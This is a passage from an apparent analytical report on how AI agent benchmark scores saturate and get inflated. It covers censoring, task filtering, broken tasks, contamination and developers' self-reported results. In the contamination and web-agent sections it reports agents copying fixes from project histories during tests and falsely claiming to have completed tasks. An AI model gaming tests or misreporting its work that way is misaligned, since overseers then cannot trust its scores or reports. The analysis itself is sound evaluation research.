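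The last reported score therefore acts as the top of the scale, so a benchmark can look nearly finished even if it is far from solved and its scores are still rising. On WebArena, the launch score was 14.4% and the latest is 61.7%, so an agent at 53.0% has covered 82% of the distance between them. If a later agent reaches 90%, the same 53.0% will be only 51% of the way.

The count of abandoned benchmarks has a similar problem. Ott and colleagues classed a benchmark as disbanded from the year of its last result. They found the most disbanded benchmarks in 2021, but their data ended in mid-2022, and they warn that this cut-off probably influenced the result. A benchmark with results in 2020 and its next one in late 2022 would have counted as disbanded.

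Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 text-only benchmarks in 2026, some of them agentic. They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that major AI developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025. From these they kept the ones that appeared in at least five reports and had reasonably current leaderboards, then added others from highly cited papers and targeted searches. To measure saturation, they compared the best score with the fifth-best:

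R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues count a benchmark as highly saturated when its index is at least 0.7, which was true of 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Of those 29, 14 had an index of at least 0.9.

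The count of 29 out of 60 depends on how the standard error treats the number of tasks. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate. A 500-task benchmark therefore counts as having about 22 tasks. If its best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 75%, the standard error is about 12 points and the index is 0.85, which is high saturation. With all 500 tasks in the formula, the standard error is under 3 points and the index is 0.03, which is low. Akhtar and colleagues compared the two versions and found that they rank the benchmarks in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.92) but put only 18% of them in the same one of the study's five saturation categories. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the count.

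A very hard benchmark also gets much the same index value as a solved one. If the best of five models solves 12% of 500 tasks and the fifth-best solves 10%, the index is 0.96. Akhtar and colleagues define this as stagnation but include it in their headline count. Builders try to launch benchmarks on which every model does badly, so some young benchmarks could count as saturated simply because they are too hard.

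That possibility affects the comparison by age. Among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. The small difference is puzzling because if benchmarks became saturated at a constant monthly rate, and 42.9% were saturated by the age of one year, about 94% should be saturated by the age of five.

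One explanation is that new benchmarks saturate much faster than old ones did, which would be evidence of acceleration. But the same numbers could arise if the young group contains benchmarks on which all models score poorly, or if developers had already stopped reporting the old benchmarks that saturated, so that mainly the durable ones still met the five-report requirement.

Akhtar and colleagues found in a joint analysis that a benchmark's age and number of tasks had the most consistent links with saturation. Benchmarks with more tasks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. More tasks mean a smaller standard error, so the same gap between models produces a lower index. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, although only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

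A single snapshot can't show when a benchmark became saturated. Two saturated five-year-old benchmarks look identical, even if one saturated after 10 months and the other after 58. A snapshot also can't show whether a benchmark stagnated and later started to separate models again.

Leaderboards can also lag behind the models. Akhtar and colleagues list BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, as unsaturated, but Wolfe reports that reasoning models had saturated it by early 2025, with nearly perfect scores. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the public leaderboard lacked the newest models, a problem that Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge for their data in general.

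### Why recent lifetimes look short

Suppose that the lifetime of a benchmark, from launch to saturation, is always between 6 and 54 months, with every length equally likely. The average is 30 months, and it never changes. Now suppose that an analyst looks up every benchmark that has saturated so far and averages their lifetimes by launch date:

| Launched | Share already saturated | Average lifetime of those |
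|---|---|---|
| 60 months ago | 100% | 30 months |
| 48 months ago | 87.5% | 27 months |
| 36 months ago | 62.5% | 21 months |
| 24 months ago | 37.5% | 15 months |
| 12 months ago | 12.5% | 9 months |

Counting only benchmarks that have saturated makes recent ones look short-lived. Benchmarks from 24 months ago appear to last half as long as those from 60 months ago, but they can only have saturated if they lasted 24 months or less, and the longer-lived ones are still running. This effect is called censoring, and it occurs in any field where researchers count only the cases that have ended.

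Claims that benchmark lifetimes are shrinking are open to this error. Chen argues that lifetimes have fallen from years to months, and contrasts ARC-AGI-1's five years with the roughly 15 months for which SWE-bench Verified could still separate the best models. The other recent cases don't show how long a benchmark lasted. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 within a year, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, came out in November 2025, six months after version 1.0, but builders may improve a test well before models saturate it. El Filali and Bedar similarly contrast the years that the image-recognition benchmarks MNIST and ImageNet remained useful with the months that benchmarks last today.

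Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, corrects for censoring. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, includes benchmarks that have not yet saturated, up to the age at which they were last observed. At each age when a benchmark saturated, the analyst takes all the benchmarks known to have lasted at least that long and calculates the share that did not saturate at that age. Multiplying these shares up to a given age gives the estimated proportion of benchmarks that last beyond it.

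Suppose that three benchmarks saturated after 8, 14 and 20 months, and that three others are unsaturated at ages 10, 16 and 24 months. At 8 months, all six are under observation and five remain unsaturated, so the estimated share of unsaturated benchmarks is 5/6. At 14 months, only four are still under observation, because one has saturated and another has been observed for only 10 months. Three of the four remain unsaturated, so the share falls to 5/6 × 3/4, or 62.5%. At 20 months, one of the remaining two is unsaturated, and the share falls to 31%. The estimated median lifetime is therefore 20 months, compared with 14 months if only the saturated benchmarks are counted.

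Applied to the imaginary record in the table above, the same method would correctly show no speedup. About 37.5% of the benchmarks launched 24 months ago have saturated, the same share as for the 60-month-old benchmarks when they were 24 months old. If progress had sped up, the newer group would have a higher share at the same age.

Applying the method to real benchmarks requires a fixed definition of saturation and the date each benchmark met it. Akhtar and colleagues' index would need scores from every month, and they recommend collecting leaderboard data continuously.

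The method also assumes that the reasons benchmarks drop out of the record are unrelated to how soon they would saturate. That is doubtful here, because researchers tend to abandon a test when a better version appears, as they did with the full SWE-bench, or when nobody is making progress on it. An analyst can treat the abandoned benchmarks as unfinished, but if they would have lasted much longer than the others, the corrected lifetimes will still be too short.

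### Earlier reports of record-fast saturation

People were complaining that benchmarks saturate quickly years before reasoning models appeared, so reasoning models can't be the only cause. *Successful language model evals* recalls how quickly GLUE and SuperGLUE saturated, which happened before reasoning models. The 2021 paper that introduced Dynabench, a platform on which people write questions that current models get wrong, charted benchmarks reaching human-level scores in less and less time. According to Ott and colleagues, the 2021 AI Index, an annual report on the state of the field, noted that language models were outpacing the available tests. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues gave the saturation of existing benchmarks as a reason for building SWE-bench.

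Similarly, models passed the average human score on most BIG-Bench tasks less than a year after its release, Wolfe writes. Researchers responded by collecting the tasks on which models still trailed people into BIG-Bench Hard. They have since replaced that with an even harder version, BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

Benchmarks were therefore already saturating quickly before 2024, so an announcement that they are saturating faster than ever is weak evidence of a recent change. But the earlier announcements don't rule one out. Progress could have been speeding up since 2018, so that each report of a new record was correct at the time. Censoring could equally have made each generation of benchmarks look shorter-lived than the last, because any recent benchmark that has already saturated must have done so quickly. The Dynabench chart is particularly prone to this problem because it shows how long models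 took to reach human level on each test, and tests that were still unsolved have no finishing date.

Progress may also have come in bursts. Ott and colleagues found some clustering of large gains on language benchmarks in 2018 and 2019, and thought that language models might have improved sharply while many benchmarks still had room for higher scores. Burnham names three later jumps that each made some benchmarks too easy: models around GPT-4 handled simple question answering, reasoning models saturated some mathematics tests, and coding agents then began to work reliably. On this view, reasoning models sped up progress for a time, but similar jumps had happened before.

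Individual cases don't show lifetimes falling steadily either. Models overtook the average person on BIG-Bench within a year of its release in 2022, while BIG-Bench Hard, made later, lasted until early 2025. GPQA lasted about two years from the end of 2023, longer than the 15 months Chen gives for SWE-bench Verified, which was released during that period. These examples use different definitions of saturation, and they were easy to find because all of them eventually saturated.

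## How tasks are chosen, corrected and trained for

Benchmark builders can get a low launch score by removing candidate tasks that current models solve. The models failed some of the remaining tasks only by bad luck, so the same models score higher on the next run.

Scores can also change after a benchmark's release because its builders repair or remove faulty tasks, or because developers train models on its tasks or similar ones.

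### What a filter does to the launch score

shash42, the pen name of the researcher Shashwat Goel, gives an extreme example. A builder runs a frontier model on a pool of tasks and keeps only the 30% that it gets wrong. The benchmark launches with a score of 0%, and people online announce that language models can't do this kind of work. But if every task is equally hard, and one model's mistakes have nothing to do with another's, a new model of the same ability will score 70%.

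Goel says these assumptions don't hold in practice. Many of the tasks the builder removed may have been easier for any current model, in which case the new model would score well below 70%. How far below depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

Suppose that a model has a probability p of solving a task on any one try, and that p varies between tasks. The chance that it fails a task k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. If the builder keeps only the tasks that the model failed on all k tries, its expected score on a fresh run is:

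re-run score = E[p(1 − p)^k] / E[(1 − p)^k]

E is the average over the whole pool. The numerator is the share of tasks that survive the filter and that the model then solves, and the denominator is the share that survive. In Goel's example, p is 0.7 for every task, and the formula gives 70% however many tries the builder makes. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the formula gives 0%, and luck plays no part in the launch score.

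Real pools probably lie between these extremes. Suppose p is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the other half, so the model scores 50% on the whole pool. Removing the tasks it solves in one try leaves a tenth of the easy tasks and nine tenths of the hard ones. The filtered benchmark is therefore one tenth easy tasks and nine tenths hard ones, and a fresh run scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. The last column of the table shows a second model that also scores 50% on the whole pool, but for which a fifth of the first model's easy tasks are hard and a fifth of its hard tasks are easy.

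| Failed tries needed to keep a task | Share of pool kept | Same model, fresh run | Second model, equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no filter) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 31% |
| 2 | 41% | 11% | 27% |
| 3 | 37% | 10% | 26% |

The builder could report a launch score of 0% whether the filter used one try or several. Extra tries remove nearly all of the luck, but the second model keeps its advantage because the filter selected tasks based on the first model's particular weaknesses. If the second model came out a few months later, a chart would show its higher score as progress.

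Filtering also makes real progress look faster. Suppose the first model's successor improves by 2 log-odds on every task. On the whole pool, the score rises from 50% to 72%, a gain of 22 points. On the benchmark filtered with one try, it rises from 18% to 50%, a gain of 32 points, because the filter removed the easy tasks, which had little room for improvement. If the builder published the original 0%, the gain appears to be 50 points. Running the first model again after filtering corrects its score from 0% to 18%, but the gain is still larger than on the whole pool.

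### Filters in real benchmarks

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) isn't an agentic benchmark, but it shows how filtering works at scale. It consists of 2,500 questions that experts wrote across more than a hundred subjects. Contributors had to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more models if it contained only text. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

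The four models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% when Phan and colleagues ran them on the finished benchmark. That is far below 18%, which suggests that most of the surviving questions were hard for them. Phan and colleagues write that the low scores are partly by design and that small changes near zero aren't strong evidence of progress. The published launch scores come from this new run, so the rise since then doesn't include the initial rebound from bad luck.

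Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmarking is Broken* that this filter unfairly penalises the models used in it and gives any new model an artificial advantage. The launch scores support this only weakly. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which weren't in the filter, scored 3.0% and 6.6%, within the range of the models that were. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, but it was a newer reasoning model, so it may simply have been better.

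Experiments on older language models show the penalty more clearly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions, then removed the questions that most classifiers got right. On the MNLI dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, which is only slightly better than guessing.

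The filter lowered every model's score, but it lowered some more than others. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same base model as it did. Phang and colleagues found a similar effect in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote questions to fool a particular model. That model, RoBERTa-Large, scored well below chance on two of the three rounds. Guessing at random would score about at chance, so the selection of questions must account for part of its low score.

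Builders of agentic benchmarks now filter against frontier models too. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) starts with 6,627 tasks from existing benchmarks and keeps the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most 33% of 18 trials. Using 18 trials protects well against luck. A task with a 50% chance of success on each trial survives this filter no more than 12% of the time, compared with 50% if the filter used one trial. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) starts with 599 candidate tasks on which models scored too high to tell apart, and keeps the groups of tasks on which three named frontier models had the lowest average scores. Averaging over a group also reduces the effect of luck, because one unlucky failure changes the average only a little.

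Other filters are milder. *OmniStepBench* (2026) ran Qwen3.5-27B three times on each single-step task and dropped those the model solved every time. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) leaves out a category only if every agent passed every task in it. *ContextBench* (2026), a test of how coding agents find relevant code, excludes tasks that most models solve, tasks on which models barely differ and tasks that need little context. This step removed more tasks than any other step and left about 1,500.

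How far real filters are from Goel's extreme case depends on whether different models fail the same tasks. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of workplace document tasks, provides a direct test. Its builders discarded the tasks that all three of their filter models solved, then ran two other models on a sample of 102 of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 92% and GLM-5.1 solved 95%, compared with about 59% and 50% of the tasks in the final benchmark. If the filter had separated tasks by luck alone, each model would have scored about the same on both sets. Similarly, *Agent-RewardBench* (2025), which tests how well models judge agents' actions, found that items that were hard for its three small filter models were also hard for others.

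Mostly the same tasks are therefore hard for different models, and the luck in a launch score is probably closer to the 18% example than to 70%. *AGORA*'s test doesn't show how much luck remains, because its filter removed only tasks that all three models solved.

Filtering can create an apparent acceleration only if builders have started to filter more, or more strictly. Builders of agentic benchmarks may have done so. In 2023, SWE-bench didn't remove tasks that models solved, while Harbor-Index and APEX-Accounting used frontier models to filter tasks in 2026. But three benchmarks are too few to establish a trend, and SWAG, a common-sense test from 2018, already used a model to remove easy questions.

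### Faulty tasks

A model can also fail a task because the task is broken. The instructions may leave out something that the tests require, or the expected answer may be wrong. Builders who select the tasks that models fail will therefore end up with a higher share of broken tasks. If 5% of the candidate tasks are impossible and this selection removes 80% of the sound ones, about 21% of the remaining tasks are impossible.

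Reviews of filtered tasks suggest that this happens. Of the 1,311 hard tasks in the Harbor-Index pool, only 307 passed an automated quality check. Not all of the rejected tasks were broken, since the check also rejected tasks that were hard for uninteresting reasons. But all four tasks that reached human review from GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant work, were impossible to pass because the converted versions never triggered events that the scoring program was waiting for. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), a study of 1,081 proposed changes to the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, likewise found that many rejected tasks weren't valid tests, even though agents struggled with them.

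Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem. Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to check a solution fully if doing so took more than five minutes. In a later audit, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible.

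Impossible tasks lower every score by the same proportion, so strong models lose more points than weak ones. If 20% of the tasks are impossible, a model that solves half of the sound tasks scores 40%, and one that solves 90% of them scores 72%. Repairing the benchmark would raise the first score by 10 points and the second by 18. If progress is 2 log-odds units a year, the repair would look like about two months of progress for the weaker model and more than seven for the stronger one.

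Faults in benchmark tasks hide progress at first, and fixing them makes it appear all at once. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a repaired version of SWE-bench, to reduce the risk of underestimating or overestimating models. A chart that joins scores on the original tasks to scores on Verified includes the effect of that repair, close to the time when agents are supposed to have started improving faster.

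### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The repair didn't remove all the faults. By February 2026, the best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI had picked the problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs.

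The auditors looked only at problems that models struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were invalid, and noted that the figure depends on how strictly reviewers judge them.

If the 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above about 84%. The later score of 93.9% means a model solved at least 50 of them, if its developers ran all 500. A model could do this by guessing the exact form the tests expect or by having seen the original fix, so some of the progress above 84% may come from memory.

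OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it gave up SWE-bench Verified, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* presents it as a clearer signal of advanced coding ability. OpenAI later audited Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, or roughly 220 of the 731 public ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real software projects. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one reader's audit of the full set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable and reports that some tests require the exact class names used in the original code.

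By OpenAI's estimate, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score 70%. Reported scores on Pro have passed 80%, so either some of the broken tasks are solvable or models had help. Switching from Verified to a benchmark with more faults also lowers scores, so later gains are measured from a lower starting point.

Faulty tasks aren't unusually common in coding benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Claude flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks, 20.6% of agentic tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks. When people checked 56 of the major findings, 73% were fully correct and another 18% partly correct, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

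Removing the tasks the auditor flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. In that part of the study, the auditor could read records of agents' attempts, so it might have flagged tasks simply because agents had failed them. Wang and colleagues tested for this and argue that it doesn't explain the extra findings.

Some faults raise scores, and repairing them would bring scores down. Epoch AI points out that a patch can pass the tests and still introduce new bugs. Wang and colleagues cite one audit that found too few tests in 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and another that put solution leakage in the original SWE-bench at 32.7%.

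Testers also differ in which tasks they run. Epoch AI excludes 16 of the 500 tasks in Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though Anthropic later fixed the problems and ran all 500. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks would score about 72% if the missing 23 counted as failures. The true effect is probably smaller because many of the missing tasks were solvable, but it still matters when records differ by a point or two.

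### Leaked answers

Once a benchmark is public, its tasks and answers can end up in models' training data, a problem called contamination. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of benchmark problems and lists contamination and the gaming of results among the recurring ones. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found more than 45% overlap between question-answering benchmarks and training data, and a test in which GPT-4 correctly filled in hidden answer options from MMLU 57% of the time, far more often than chance.

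SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to training contamination because its bug reports and fixes were public before the benchmark existed. Blockchain News reports that OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had been trained on the solutions. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. The finding is harder to dismiss as an attack on competitors because it includes OpenAI's own GPT-5.2.

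An agent can also look up an answer during the test. The best measurement of this effect comes from Cursor, a coding software company, and is reported in a company blog post by Hyrax (2026). Cursor examined runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor hid the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell by a similar amount.

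Retrieved fixes accounted for 63% of the tasks the model solved, or about 55 of the original 87 points, but the score dropped by only 14 points. The model must therefore have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks once it couldn't look up the answer. The 14 points could overstate cheating, because restricting the web also cuts off documentation that a human programmer would use, but the restrictions can't remove anything the model memorised in training. At a rate of 2 log-odds a year, the drop equals about five and a half months of progress. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied fixes from project histories.

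Analysts can try to detect and remove leaked tasks, but *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) shows that scores stay somewhat inflated unless the detector catches almost every leaked task. Suppose a model scores 100% on leaked tasks and 60% on clean ones, and the detector misses 10% of the leaked tasks and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. If half of the benchmark has leaked, removal lowers the score from 80% to 64%, close to the true 60%. If 90% has leaked, half of the remaining tasks are leaked, and the score after removal is 80%. Removing tasks can also bias the score, because the remaining tasks may not be typical of the benchmark.

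Leaked answers raise scores more as a benchmark ages, because each new generation of models trains on more recent text. Luck in filtering, by contrast, raises scores right after launch. Models from before the launch that are tested later get no help from the benchmark's release, so contamination makes the later part of the curve steeper, which can look like acceleration on an old benchmark.

### Training for the test

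Developers can also train on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using the benchmark. SWE-bench's method for building tasks is public and doesn't depend on its 12 projects, so anyone can collect bug fixes from other projects, keep those that make a failing test pass, and use the tests as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model trained this way should get better at fixing well-described bugs in Python projects with good tests.

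Training on tasks similar to a benchmark's changes the model itself, unlike luck in how tasks are filtered. Goel suggests that benchmark builders imagine a model trained on similar tasks until it scores 90%, then ask what it still couldn't do. If it still couldn't do most of the job, the benchmark measures a narrower skill than its name implies.

His example is PostTrainBench, in which an agent has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model. The benchmark is meant to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. But the best agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, mostly train the small model on text that stronger models have already produced. Finding a strong model to copy is a useful skill, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy from.

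It is hard to measure how much of the rise comes from this kind of training. One way is to compare scores on two tests of the same skill, only one of which developers have had time to train for. In the autumn of 2025, the best score was about 75% on SWE-bench Verified, then a year old, and 23.3% on the new SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, the best score on the sound tasks would be about 33%, still more than 40 points lower than on Verified. But Pro's tasks are also harder and cover more programming languages, so the gap is only an upper limit on the effect of training for the older test.

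A cleaner comparison would use new tasks built the same way as the old benchmark's, from bugs fixed after the models' training ended. A lower score on these would indicate leaked answers. Equally difficult tasks in a different form, such as bugs without a written report, would then show how far the skill transfers. Existing evidence is indirect. Ho and colleagues found weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code, and scores on WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems, show no acceleration. Both results are consistent with a real gain that is larger on the skills developers train for.

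## Developers' own scores against independent runs

Scores can also rise because benchmark builders and model developers usually test under different conditions. Builders typically run several models once each through the same plain harness, on a research budget. Developers test later, with a harness tuned for their own model, and can afford more attempts and more computing per task. A frontier curve that joins the two sets of scores shows the whole difference as progress.

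Suppose a model scores 20% when the benchmark's builders run it. It would score 35% in its developer's tuned harness, but nobody publishes that number. A year later, the developer reports that the model's successor scores 50% in the tuned harness. The published scores rise by 30 points, but 15 of those points come from the change of harness. In log-odds, the harness accounts for 55% of the rise.

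Switching to a tuned harness raises the curve only once. If the next successor improves by the same amount in log-odds, it scores 65% in that harness, so the chart shows a gain of 30 points followed by one of 15, which looks like a slowdown. The switch therefore makes the start of a benchmark's curve too steep. It can create an apparent acceleration across several years only if the gap between plain and tuned set-ups grows, or if more benchmarks than usual are new at the same time.

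Extra attempts can matter as much as the harness. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 10% chance of solving each task in the other half. With one attempt per task, it scores 40%. If its developer allows four attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, it scores 67%. Publishing the best of five complete runs adds only about 2 points if the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points.

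### Six web agents on 300 new tasks

The best-known check on developers' claims tested web-browsing agents. In early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. The researchers took or adapted 225 of the tasks from Mind2Web, an earlier crowdsourced collection, and its offshoot Mind2Web-Live, and wrote the other 75. They graded difficulty by the number of steps a person needed, with 83 easy tasks (up to 5 steps), 143 medium and 74 hard (11 or more).

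Xue and colleagues ran six agents on these tasks, starting each one on the relevant website and telling it not to use Google Search. At least two people judged every run from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers also tested WebJudge, an automatic judge that uses a language model to list a task's requirements, pick out the important screenshots and decide whether the agent succeeded. The table shows the share of tasks that each judge counted as solved.

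| Agent | Model | People | WebJudge with o4-mini | WebJudge with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | GPT-4o | 30.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% |
| Agent-E | GPT-4o | 28.0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |
| Browser Use | GPT-4o | 30.0% | 26.0% | 40.1% |
| Claude Computer Use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.0% | 24.0% | 35.8% |
| Claude Computer Use | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| Operator | OpenAI's own | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% |

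The best agent, OpenAI's Operator, solved 61% of the tasks, far below the claims of nearly 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues also stress that most of the recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple harness from early 2024. The test had 300 tasks, so each of the four lowest scores is uncertain by almost 3 points, and these agents performed about equally well.

Xue and colleagues ran SeeAct, which dates from early 2024, and the newer Agent-E and Browser Use on the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Their comparison therefore shows that the two newer harnesses added nothing to that model, but it provides little evidence about progress in models. SeeAct may also have had an advantage, because three of the study's authors had helped to build it and its builders first tested it on live websites with tasks from Mind2Web, the source of most of the new benchmark.

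The same table contains good evidence of real progress. Anthropic released the two Claude models four months apart, in October 2024 and February 2025, and the newer one solved 56% of the tasks compared with 29% for the older one. It did better at every level of difficulty, with the same kind of harness and the same human judges. The gain is 1.1 log-odds, or more than 3 a year at that pace. Nobody had tuned either model for the benchmark, because it did not yet exist. Xue and colleagues also switched off Claude 3.7's thinking mode and limited it to 50 steps to save money, so it might have scored higher with more resources.

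Operator's lead over the weaker agents is harder to interpret. It ran on OpenAI's own remote browser, worked for up to 44 minutes on a task and took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it solved. At that pace, a task that takes a person 11 steps would take Operator about 29. The three open-source agents had a limit of 25 steps. They rarely explored a site that thoroughly, so the limit may have had little effect on their scores, but it would have cut off an agent that worked like Operator.

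### How much a harder test explains

A fall from nearly 90% on one benchmark to 61% or 30% on another could occur because the second benchmark is harder, so it doesn't by itself show that developers exaggerated. To check, Xue and colleagues built a deliberately crude agent that types a query into Google, opens a result and looks for the answer there, without clicking around the website. It solved 51% of a 100-task sample from WebVoyager and 22% of a 100-task sample from Online-Mind2Web. In the Online-Mind2Web sample, it solved almost half of the easy tasks and 3% of the hard ones.

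The search-only agent's drop from 51% on WebVoyager to 22% on Online-Mind2Web is 1.3 log-odds. If Online-Mind2Web were harder by that much for every agent, one that scored 90% on WebVoyager would score about 71% on Online-Mind2Web. Operator scored about 10 points below that, and Browser Use, whose developers had also claimed nearly 90% on WebVoyager, scored about 40 points below it. This suggests that the harder test explains most of Operator's drop and less than half of Browser Use's. The estimate is rough because the search-only agent can't fill in forms or set filters, and the extra difficulty could be larger or smaller for a capable agent.

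The automatic judge probably explains part of the remaining gap. Browser Use's developers scored their WebVoyager runs with the benchmark's own judge, which reads the agent's final answer. Agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't, and the judge tends to count those claims as successes. When Xue and colleagues ran Browser Use on their own tasks and scored it the same way, with GPT-4o as the judge, its verdicts matched human ones only 71% of the time. The ban on Google Search must also have lowered scores, because about half of WebVoyager's tasks can be solved with little more than Google Search.

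Scores on WebVoyager have kept rising. Steel, which sells browser tools for agents and lists benchmark results, put the top score at 98.5% in July 2026. On a chart of WebVoyager alone, agents would appear to have almost mastered the web.

### Where Online-Mind2Web stands now

Developers soon reported scores that high on the new benchmark too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, from March 2026, lists Online-Mind2Web scores of 92.8% for GPT-5.4 and 70.9% for Agent Mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser. This compares a model with a product, so the difference doesn't measure the gain from one model to the next. On WebArena-Verified, another browsing test in the same announcement, GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 65.4%, a difference of only about 2 points.

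Browser Use, which makes the harness of the same name, lists its own commercial agent first, at 97%. According to Steel's *Online-Mind2Web*, a list from April 2026, Browser Use measured this score with a judge it had built itself. The highest human-judged score on the list is 78.7%, for Yutori's Navigator. The best self-judged agent therefore scored about 18 points higher than the best human-judged one, although the two agents also differ in other ways.

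Yutori published scores from both people and WebJudge for four agents:

| Agent | People | WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

WebJudge was stricter than people for three of the agents and more lenient for the fourth, so Claude 4.5 moves from last place to second. Some of this strictness comes from WebJudge's instructions. If a user asks for items under $50 and the agent sets the site's filter to under $25, the run counts as a failure. An agent that types all the requirements into a search box also fails if the task calls for a filter. A developer who writes a new judge can relax such rules, and many users would agree with the change, but the new scores are then not directly comparable with the old ones.

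Even lists of published scores disagree. Browser Use lists the agent ABP at 86% and the agent TinyFish at 81%, while Steel lists them at 90.5% and 90.0%. Both agents' developers have published the results of their runs, so outsiders can check which tasks the lists count differently. Browser Use points out that OpenAI has not published its judge, harness or results for each task, so outsiders cannot do the same check for GPT-5.4.

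The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that takes no part in this competition, found much lower scores. It runs many models in shared harnesses and lists 22 results on its *Online Mind2Web* page. The best is 42.3%, for GPT-5 in SeeAct. The team has since paused updates, so the list contains no model released after August 2025.

The measured rate of progress depends on the starting score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 42.3% in a plain harness that OpenAI didn't choose. GPT-5.4, released seven months later, scored 92.8% by OpenAI's own report, a gain of 4.9 log-odds a year. The rate falls to 1.8 log-odds a year if the starting point is Operator's 61.3% from January 2025, which human judges graded. Most of the difference between the two rates comes from the plain harness used for GPT-5.

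OSU NLP, the Ohio State University group that runs Online Mind2Web, has tried to make scores comparable. It keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic judging. It tells entrants to start from the specified websites and to leave agents' own statements out of the record that WebJudge reads, because those statements cause false positives. Since July 2026, an outside company, Careerflow, has handled human judging (Kohli, 2026, *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*). That should make new entries more reliable, but it doesn't change the older scores that developers judged themselves.

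### A second test on live websites

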